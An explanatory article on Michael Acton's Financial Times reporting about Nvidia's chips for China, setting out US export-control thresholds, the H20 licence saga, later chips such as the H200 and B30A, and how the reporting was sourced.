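# Michael Acton's Financial Times reporting on Nvidia's chips for China and the H20 restrictions

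## Who Michael Acton is and what he has reported

Michael Acton is a San Francisco-based reporter for the Financial Times (FT), a London business daily. He covers, among other subjects, whether Nvidia can sell its AI chips in China. Nvidia is a Californian company whose chips train and run most of the world's large AI systems. The US government has limited such sales since 2022, arguing that advanced AI has military uses, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that comply with the rules. The US has since tightened and loosened those rules more than once, and the Chinese authorities have pressed Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

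In November 2026, Washington still barred exports to China of Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's most advanced generations of chips, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). It allowed sales of the H200, an older and less powerful chip, and took 25% of the proceeds. But American conditions complicated the shipments, and Beijing was reportedly in no hurry to receive them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has pressed for more sales and warns that the controls encourage Chinese competitors. Acton writes news rather than opinion about this dispute, so his stories don't show what he thinks of export controls.

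Before covering Nvidia, Acton reported on Apple and competition law, the rules governments use to police monopolies and mergers. The two stories on Nvidia and China known to carry his byline both date from 2026, though he may well have covered the company earlier. The A800 and H800, the first chips Nvidia weakened for Chinese buyers, reached the market in 2022 and 2023, long before either story.

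### The stories that carry his name

| Date | Co-author | Finding | Sources the FT cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | None confirmed | A US security review was holding up H200 sales that President Trump had approved | People familiar with the discussions |
| May 2026 | Zijing Wu | China blocked imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card that Nvidia made for the Chinese market | A document and two people with knowledge of the matter |

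Neither story is mainly about the H20, the chip at the centre of the dispute in 2025. The FT covered the H20 at length, but its China, Washington and technology correspondents share the subject, so not all of that coverage is Acton's.

The FT's story of 15 July 2025 could easily be misattributed to Acton. The White House had announced in April that it would restrict sales of the H20, as Fortune (2025) recounted, and in July it reversed course. The FT's report on the reversal concerns the same company, chip and two governments as Acton's beat, but Eleanor Olcott, Zijing Wu and Joe Miller wrote it. Anyone who credited it to Acton would also be wrong about whose contacts it relied on. That matters when sources are unnamed, because the reporter's record is one of the few things a reader can use to judge the report.

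An FT report from earlier that month, on a planned China version of the RTX Pro 6000 chip, also seems to be by other reporters. *Nvidia To Resume China Chip Sales Again With RTX Pro*, a blog post from the investment firm Link Ventures, credits it to Zijing Wu and Cheng Leng. Acton's authorship is unconfirmed for four more FT stories: the H20 charge of April 2025, the revenue-sharing deal of August 2025, the H200 approval of December 2025 and the limit on cloud companies' Chinese business of November 2026. The safe wording for all four is "the FT reported".

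### How the stories are sourced

Readers can hardly check some of this news, but they can easily check the April 2025 story. Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the US government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China and several other countries, as Business Standard reported. In the same filing, Nvidia said it expected a charge of about $5.5 billion. Anyone can look up the filing, and publicly traded companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so it matters little which newspaper a reader gets the story from.

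Stories about what officials are doing in private usually rest on unnamed sources. The stock phrase "people familiar with the matter" can cover an official, a company employee, a customer or a lawyer. The reporter knows who they are, but readers don't, so they can't judge how close the sources were to the decision or what they hoped to gain by talking. An official who dislikes a sale and a supplier who is desperate for it might both want it reported that a review is dragging on.

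In August 2025 the FT reported that Nvidia and its American rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, as a condition of getting export licences. Its unnamed sources included a US official, according to Capital Brief's *Trump administration to take 15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip revenues*. Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference a day later, as the Associated Press reported in *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), so the central claim no longer depends on the FT's unnamed sources.

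Acton's February 2026 story got no such confirmation. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither Nvidia nor the State Department immediately answered questions sent outside business hours, according to the agency's dispatch in The Standard, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. The existence of a review could be checked, because in January the Commerce Department had eased the curbs on the H200 but required other departments, including State and Defense, to review licence applications. Only people inside the process could say whether the review was holding up sales and whether Chinese customers were waiting to learn the terms before they ordered. By mid-May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any, TechRepublic reported in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).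 The later approvals fit the FT's account of an unfinished review but don't show what had slowed it.

Acton and Wu had firmer evidence for their May 2026 story. According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, the FT cited two people with knowledge of the matter and a document confirming that the RTX 5090D V2 was on a list of banned goods at Chinese customs. A document's wording is fixed and does not depend on anyone's memory. Somebody still chose to show it to a journalist, though, and readers without a copy have to trust that the reporters verified it and read it correctly.

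The November 2026 report is probably the hardest to test. It said Nvidia had told its data-centre partners, which rent out computing power, to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) notes that the FT cited five people, which is a respectable number. But Nvidia reportedly passed the rule on by word of mouth, through its sales force and regional teams, so there would be no document to find. The company neither confirmed nor denied the rule when the news agency AFP asked. Outside evidence could still emerge, for instance if a cloud company disclosed such a term to its investors, but that might take a while because the rule covers only new contracts.

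A dozen outlets carrying an FT story don't confirm it if they all rely on the FT's sources and none has made its own inquiries. Details also change as outlets retell a story. Tom's Hardware described a customs list of banned goods, while The Next Web, in *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, wrote that China had stopped granting import permits on 15 May. Those may be two descriptions of the same act, but officials can resume issuing permits more quietly than they can remove a product from a list. It is better to read the original article where possible, and the technology site Ars Technica republishes some FT stories.

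### What an AI chip does

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which the company originally designed for 3D graphics in video games. Those graphics require the same small calculation for millions of points on a screen. An ordinary processor does relatively few calculations at a time, each very fast, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work side by side. AI involves much the same kind of repeated calculation. An AI model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, called parameters, and a computer runs the model by multiplying the input by those numbers and adding up the results, billions of times over.

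*Training* builds the model from data. The computer uses the unfinished model to predict something, such as the next word of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for trillions of words, on thousands of chips that may run for months. *Inference* runs the finished model to produce answers. The parameters stay fixed, and a single answer takes very little computation compared with the training run. But a popular service has to produce millions of answers a day, so inference can also require a great many chips.

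The figure that people usually quote for a chip is its arithmetic speed. For inference, *memory bandwidth* can matter more. This is how much data the chip can move to and from its memory each second. A language model typically writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte, which makes 70 gigabytes. A chip with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second needs 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds to read them all once, so it can write at most about 57 pieces per second for a single user. Cut the bandwidth to 1,000 gigabytes per second and the ceiling falls to about 14, however quick the arithmetic. (Operators get round some of this by serving many users in one pass, which makes arithmetic speed matter again.)

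The best AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor. HBM is much faster and much more expensive than the memory on an ordinary graphics card.

The other important figure is the speed of the *interconnect*, the link through which chips exchange data. Nvidia's is called NVLink. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers divide them among many chips, which must pass intermediate results back and forth. During training, the chips must also combine their corrections to the parameters before the next round can start. If the link is slow, expensive processors sit idle while they wait for data.

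Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the H20's high-speed connectivity had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers. One H20 is much slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best chips, but a buyer who connects enough of them with fast links can build a very powerful machine. These concerns also explain which parts Nvidia takes out of its chips for China. The planned China version of the RTX Pro 6000 would lack both HBM and NVLink, according to Priyadarshini (2025) in *Nvidia Plans AI Chip Launch for China in 2025*, which summarised the FT's report.

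### What an export licence is

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department for a sale that export rules would otherwise forbid. The seller applies, and the department can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. It can also delay its decision, and for a company holding a large stock of unsold chips, a long delay works much like a refusal. The April 2025 notice therefore hurt Nvidia badly even though it was not formally a ban. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H20, but it could not ship any until the department approved, and it had no way of knowing when that would be.

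By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The licences did not oblige them to buy it, and the Chinese government can stop the chips at customs or tell companies not to buy them.

"US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP in the article that China Money Network carried. He gave the example of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that complies fully with the rules while a customer logs in from Shenzhen, China. Many Chinese AI developers rent computing power abroad this way, and the reported 51% rule would squeeze that business.

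Nvidia can avoid applying for a licence by selling an export-compliant chip, one with performance low enough that US rules don't require a licence to sell it to China. Business Standard noted that Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the curbs then in force. The US government later required a licence for it anyway.

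## How Nvidia designed chips to fit the export rules

### What counts as export-compliant

Whether a chip counts as export-compliant depends on the rules in force at the time. The H800 qualified until the US rewrote its rules in October 2023, and the H20 qualified until April 2025. Both lost that status without any change to their design. Any H20 that Nvidia sold under licence after April 2025 was still weakened but, strictly speaking, no longer export-compliant.

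Nvidia cut down the H20 to fit the export limits, but it built the H200 for customers everywhere, and that chip far exceeds them. Washington let the H200 into China by changing how officials treat licence applications. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, began to review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* put the H200 at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X at 20,800 TPP and 6,000 GB/s. The bureau named both chips as examples, so it presumably set the ceilings to include them.

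Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Colette Kress became the company's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026. On 17 November she said Nvidia had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Washington had issued new export rules the day before.

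A smuggled chip is typically an ordinary full-strength product, such as an H100, that somebody shipped to China without the required licence. Nvidia did not design it for China, and a buyer could not tell from its specifications that it was contraband.

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the original limits for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once:

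- **Interconnect:** 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, counting both directions together and leaving out the chip's traffic with its own memory.
- **Computing power:** 4,800 or more, which the bureau calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

The rules multiply speed by bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

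The rule covered only chips that reached its limits on both computing power and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either, and it lowered the interconnect speed. The A800 was an A100, then Nvidia's established data-centre chip, with its interconnect slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 slowed from 900 to 400. Nvidia did not slow the arithmetic that AI uses, so the H800 had more than three times the rule's limit on computing power and still needed no licence. The interconnect slowdown had to be permanent because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster speed.

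A slow link between chips is mainly a problem in training, and engineers can partly work around it by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s, according to *The H20 Problem*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. IFP blames the slow response of officials in Washington, who left the H800 on sale for nearly seven months. But DeepSeek's results also suggest that limiting interconnect speed was a weak restriction from the start.

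### October 2023: the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached a similar view in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which explained that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau replaced the interconnect test with two measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the interconnect test.

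TPP is the older computing-power score with a stricter definition. The formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so in practice TPP is the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Manufacturers also advertise a faster "sparse" speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros, but the bureau ignores it.

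Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. The bureau added this measure to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using many smaller chips. If a company divides a powerful processor into four equal chips, each has a quarter of the TPP but the same performance density, because its area is also a quarter of the original.

For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows.

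| TPP | Performance density | Consequence for a sale to China | Does it cover the H20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which officials presume they will deny | No, TPP too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, which officials presume they will deny | No, density too low |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, to which officials can object | No, TPP 32 points too low |
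| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice, to which officials can object | No, density too low |

The answers in the last column come from a short calculation. The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its 16-bit speed of 148 trillion gives the same result (148 × 16). SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Both chips use the same silicon die, which has an area of 814 square millimetres according to Wikipedia.

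| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |

The H20 therefore has about 15% of the H100's computing power. It falls just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold, which is almost certainly deliberate. Dylan Patel, Daniel Nishball and Myron Xie of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis noticed this within weeks of the new rule. Their article *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) described the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density.

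A large processor that does little arithmetic is wasteful to manufacture, but the H20's size helped it fit the rules because the extra area lowered its density. With the same TPP on 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have had a density of at least 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to notify the government before selling it. At 400 square millimetres, the density would have been exactly 5.92, the level at which officials presume denial.

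Switching off cores accounts for only part of the H20's reduced performance. The 41% cut in cores that Wccftech reported would have left the H20 with roughly 59% of the H100's arithmetic performance, four times what it has, so Nvidia must also have slowed the AI arithmetic in the remaining cores. The 28% gap in Wccftech's headline comes from a single synthetic test and is a poor guide to how the two chips compare in AI training.

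### Why the H20 is still good at inference

The 2023 rules did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 had. The bureau had also dropped interconnect speed as a criterion, so Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 therefore had more memory and a faster interconnect than the H800 it replaced, although it was much slower at arithmetic.

The H20 has a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, the same as the chip in the earlier example. That chip, running a model with 70 billion parameters, could write at most 57 pieces of text per second for one user. The H100 needs 0.0209 seconds to read the same parameters, so it can write at most 48 per second.

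The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so each piece of text takes 140 billion operations. At 296 trillion operations per second, the H20 finishes these in about 0.0005 seconds and spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory. The H100 finishes nearly seven times sooner but waits longer for data. Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new China chips, which their headline identified as the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at this kind of work, and IFP also put the advantage at 20%. The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, which could account for nearly all of the advantage.

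That figure does not hold for all inference, because arithmetic speed matters more when an operator serves many users in one pass. On these simplified numbers, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so the H100 is much faster at high user counts. It also processes long prompts faster, because a chip can work on all the words of a prompt together without fetching the parameters again for each one. The H20's extra 16 gigabytes of memory, however, leave more room for the working data that each conversation needs.

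The H20 was therefore poor for training but competitive for many kinds of inference. That compromise may have seemed acceptable when the bureau wrote the 2023 rule, but IFP argues that it soon stopped being so because developers began using inference to build models too. They use existing models to generate training data, and in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Newer "reasoning" models also write at length before they answer, which takes more inference.

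### April 2025: limits on bandwidth

Shortly before the US restricted the H20, IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the export limits, and the requirement that Washington sent to Nvidia in April 2025 covered it. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", so a chip could now need a licence even if its processing power was low.

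Nvidia gave no numbers in that passage, but a literal reading would put the memory bandwidth limit at the H20's own 4,000 gigabytes per second. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the limit was 1,400, about a third of that. Outsiders can't look up the figure because the government notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule as it had in 2022 and 2023. The chips Nvidia later designed fit the lower number much better.

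### The Blackwell versions

**RTX Pro 6000D.** On 9 July 2025 the FT, citing multiple sources, reported that Nvidia would release a new AI chip for China in September. It was to be a modified version of the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell processor, without HBM or NVLink. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia to Launch China-Exclusive Chip in September* retold this as the removal of both features, which is misleading because the ordinary RTX Pro 6000 has neither. It is a card for workstations and servers that uses the cheaper kind of memory found in graphics cards. Nvidia needed to reduce the speed of that memory, from about 1,800 gigabytes per second to 1,398 by Reuters' account, just under the reported limit of 1,400.

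Nvidia confirmed part of the FT's story within days. While Huang was visiting Beijing, Nvidia announced a "fully compliant" RTX Pro GPU for China and recommended it for "digital twin" AI (detailed simulations of factories and warehouses). The announcement gave no model number, specifications or release date. The FT later reported that Chinese companies had received the chip for testing and that several had indicated they would order tens of thousands. China's internet regulator then told them to stop, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). The chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, needed no American approval, but Beijing closed the market to it.

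Reuters also reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a stronger chip for China, the B30A. Blackwood wrote in *Nvidia's new B30A chip* that the planned chip would have half the computing power and memory of the B300, Nvidia's flagship at the time, but keep NVLink intact. The B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, while the B30A would have one die and four stacks, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

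On these specifications, the B30A would not comply with the export rules, although Blackwood counts it among Nvidia's export-compliant chips. IFP calculated that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times over the US threshold. The second figure must refer to the lowest TPP in the rule, 1,600, since 12 times the H20's TPP is about 28,400. That is about six times the 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence whatever its density, and it even exceeds the ceiling of 21,000 that the bureau set for the H200 in January 2026. Halving the number of dies would not reduce the performance density.

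The B30A was therefore only a proposal, which Nvidia could sell only if the US government made an exception. President Trump had said that August that he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. Halving a B300's performance limits Chinese customers less if the price is also halved, because they can connect as many chips as they can afford. Nvidia was expected to charge about half as much for the B30A as for a B300. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay only about 20% more for a training cluster of B30As than an American one would for an equally powerful cluster of B300s. IFP was campaigning against the sale, and its estimate relies on reported specifications that it warned might change. But any chip with half the performance at half the price would raise the same problem. IFP reported that Trump later refused to let China have the B30A. In November 2026, the US still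 barred exports of Blackwell chips to China.

The **RTX 5090D V2** is a graphics card for gamers that can also run AI models. The 2023 rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion AI operations per second for the card, using 4-bit numbers and the sparse shortcut. Without the shortcut, the speed is half that, so the TPP is 1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750, again just below the limit.

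The RTX 5090D V2, which went on sale in China in August 2025, had the same computing power as the original 5090D, but Nvidia cut its memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second. That put the bandwidth below the limit of 1,400 that Reuters had reported. The V2 needed no export licence, and Chinese shops sold it for about nine months before Beijing blocked imports, as Acton and Wu reported in May 2026.

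### The chips compared

| Chip | Rule that shaped it | What Nvidia cut | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Interconnect, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Sold in China until the October 2023 rule required a licence |
| H800 | October 2022 | Interconnect, from 900 to 400 GB/s | Sold in China until the October 2023 rule required a licence |
| H20 | October 2023 | Computing power, to 15% of the H100's | Sold freely until April 2025; US later agreed to license it, but Beijing discouraged purchases |
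| H200 | None; not designed for China | Nothing | US allowed licensed sales in 2026; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November |
| RTX Pro 6000D | April 2025 limits | Memory bandwidth, to a reported 1,398 GB/s | Tested in China; regulator told companies to cancel orders in September 2025 |
| B30A | None; exceeds the limits | Half of the B300's computing power and memory | Reported but never approved for China |
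| RTX 5090D V2 | October 2023 and April 2025 limits | Memory, to 24 GB and 1,344 GB/s; computing power already reduced in the RTX 5090D | Sold in China from August 2025; Beijing blocked imports in May 2026 |

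## How Washington restricted the H20 and then allowed its sale

### Bans, licence requirements, assurances and licences

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales of the H20 to China, and in July it promised to grant licences. News reports often say instead that the US banned the chip in April and lifted the ban in July. Fortune (2025), for instance, wrote on 1 August that the Trump administration had blocked sales of the chip in April, and described events "after the ban was lifted". When the article appeared, Nvidia still had no licence and could not ship any H20s to China.

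| Term | What it means | What Nvidia can do | When it applied to the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The government forbids the sale and offers no route to permission | Nothing | Never formally |
| Licence requirement | The seller needs permission before it ships | Apply and wait | From 9 April 2025 |
| Assurance | Officials say they will grant licences | Apply and take orders, but not ship | From 14 July 2025 |
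| Licence | The Commerce Department permits particular sales, often with conditions | Ship, if the customer still wants the chips | From August 2025 |

A government assurance can be commercially valuable, but it is only a statement of intent, and the government can withdraw it as easily as it gave it.

### April 2025: a reprieve and then a licence requirement

Pressure to restrict the H20 grew from January 2025, when the quality of a chatbot from DeepSeek surprised American politicians. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip. Chinese companies expected restrictions and stocked up. The technology news site The Information reported that they bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Much of that was probably orders rather than deliveries, because Nvidia later reported H20 sales of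 only $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April.

On 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where seats cost $1 million each. Five days later the American broadcaster NPR published Feng and Allyn's (2025) *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, which reported that the White House had put its planned restrictions on hold. It cited two unnamed sources who knew of the plan, one of whom said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres.

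On 9 April, the day NPR reported the reprieve, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. NPR's sources may have been out of date, or the White House may have changed its mind within days. The reported reprieve had no legal effect. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day. Nellis and Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department applied the same requirement to AMD's MI308, a comparable chip.

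Nvidia said it expected a charge of about $5.5 billion for H20s in stock, commitments to buy more from suppliers, and related reserves. Such a charge is an accounting loss on goods the company no longer expects to sell. When Nvidia published its results on 28 May, the actual charge was $4.5 billion, because it had found other uses for some of the materials. Neither figure includes lost sales, and Nvidia said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026) still gave the write-down as $5.5 billion, the original estimate.

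### July and August 2025: the assurance and the 15% payment

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was reapplying for H20 licences and that the government had given it "assurances" that it would get them, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the US should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

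The Commerce Department began issuing licences in August. The FT then first reported the 15% revenue share, and Trump confirmed it the next day and said he had initially asked Huang for 20%.

Lawyers objected at once. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for handling a licence application. Defenders of the deal could argue that the H20 travels from Taiwan to China and is never exported from an American state. This may resolve the constitutional problem, but the ban on licence fees would still apply. They could also argue that the payment was not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, but this is a weak argument when the government can withhold the licence from a company that refuses. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue, but they wanted the licences, and no court is known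 to have ruled on the question.

A simpler objection is that if the H20 endangers national security, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it any safer. *Export Controls*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that opposes expanding the controls, likewise criticized the government for using them to raise revenue.

The government does not seem to have formalised the 15% payment. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that officials expected a share of 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it. Some months later, after the US had blocked the B30A, The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* reported that the arrangement was still not final. There is no public sign that the government collected the money. The sum would have been small, since Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

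### The case for restricting the H20

Supporters of restriction point to the H20's strength at inference, which Chinese companies need both to serve users and to develop new models. The best reply is that the H20 loses its advantage over the H100 when many users share a chip, as they do with a popular chatbot, so it is a poor substitute for the chips that American companies buy. But Chinese companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s, so the chip must have been much better than what they could otherwise get.

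Their next premise is that China lacks equivalent chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry at Tufts University, told Feng and Allyn that the H20 was better than many, "perhaps most", Chinese chips and that China could not make enough of its own. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, already had a chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, that was much faster than the H20 at arithmetic. This counters Miller's point about quality, but not his point about quantity. If China cannot make enough good chips, it still gains from every H20 it imports.

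The last step in the argument is that sales add to China's AI capacity and, through it, to its military capacity. IFP alleged that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of US limits on supercomputers in China. Huang replies that the Chinese armed forces would not rely on American technology that Washington could cut off at any time. That is plausible for future purchases but less so for chips already in China, which will keep working whatever Washington does later.

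The government can also make licences conditional on civilian use. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo on the later H200 licences, called it "structurally very difficult" to verify how a buyer inside China uses a chip. Chips can be moved after they clear customs, shell companies can hide the real owner, and China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. Buyers might also resell the chips abroad. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that semiconductors have reached Russia through China despite Western sanctions.

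### The case for selling it

The argument for sales depends heavily on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those programs must be converted to run on Huawei chips. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA if they can buy Nvidia chips, making it hard for Huawei to attract them. Otherwise, they would have to learn Huawei's tools and might then have little reason to switch back.

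This is probably right about developers' habits, but a limited supply of weakened chips may not be enough to preserve them. A Chinese company that has seen Washington suddenly cut off the H20 has good reason to prepare to use Huawei's chips even while it buys Nvidia's. Developers can also keep using CUDA on chips they rent abroad.

Supporters of sales add that restrictions fund Huawei, since Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips spend the money with its competitors, who use it for research. Huang estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. CSIS similarly argued that the controls had led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency in chips.

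One reply is that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. The US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines and memory needed for advanced chips, so extra revenue wouldn't easily get Huawei more of them. Another reply is that Beijing would have protected Huawei from Nvidia even if the US hadn't. In 2026, Washington allowed sales of the much stronger H200, but Beijing restricted purchases to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing became so protective because American policy had made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, but China's plans for its own chip industry are older than the controls.

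Much of the dispute is about whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits the supply of Chinese chips. If demand is the limit, an imported H20 mostly replaces a Huawei chip, and there is little reason to deny Nvidia the revenue. If manufacturing is the limit, the H20 adds to everything Huawei can make. Chinese companies have remained short of computing power while Huawei's factories expand, which suggests that manufacturing is the limit for now. The argument about Huawei's long-term growth is harder to settle, because a shortage today is also a reason to build more factories.

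### The H200 and Acton's February 2026 story

In early December 2025 Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This went well beyond the H20 decision, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. The case-by-case licence reviews that began in mid-January came with a long list of conditions. TechBriefly and the Institute for Security and Technology described the main ones:

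- An outside laboratory must test the chips in the US before they go to China.
- China may receive no more than half as many as American customers buy, and the exporter must certify that the US has an adequate supply.
- Licensees must identify the final users, keep the chips from military use, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The government also takes 25%, but collects it differently from the 15% payment. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which pass through the US on their way to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the US. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the chips were presumably routed through the US to avoid the objection to taxing exports.

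Nearly two months after Trump's announcement, no H200s had shipped to China. On 3 February 2026 Acton reported in the FT that the sales were waiting for a national security review. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department was pushing for tougher restrictions that would make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that damaged US security. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions. According to Reuters' summary of the story, the Energy Department also had to review applications. Huang had said the week before that the licence was being finalised.

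Acton's account makes commercial sense. Conditions on users and remote access would affect how a company such as Alibaba runs its data centres, and Nvidia was demanding full payment upfront with no refunds. Few buyers would commit billions of dollars on those terms without knowing what they could do with the chips.

Partial support came a week later, when Lutnick told a congressional hearing on 10 February that his department had worked out the licence terms with the State Department and that Nvidia had to accept them (Lahiri, 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*). This confirms that the State Department helped set the conditions. Nvidia had reportedly not agreed to terms intended to keep the chips from China's military, so by then the delay may have been a negotiation between Nvidia and the government as much as an argument between departments.

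On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported the testimony, which is much better evidence than an unnamed source but establishes only that there were no sales. The cause could have been the security review, Nvidia's reluctance to accept the terms, or Beijing's restrictions on buyers. It could easily have been a combination of these, and CSIS later attributed the lack of meaningful shipments to both governments.

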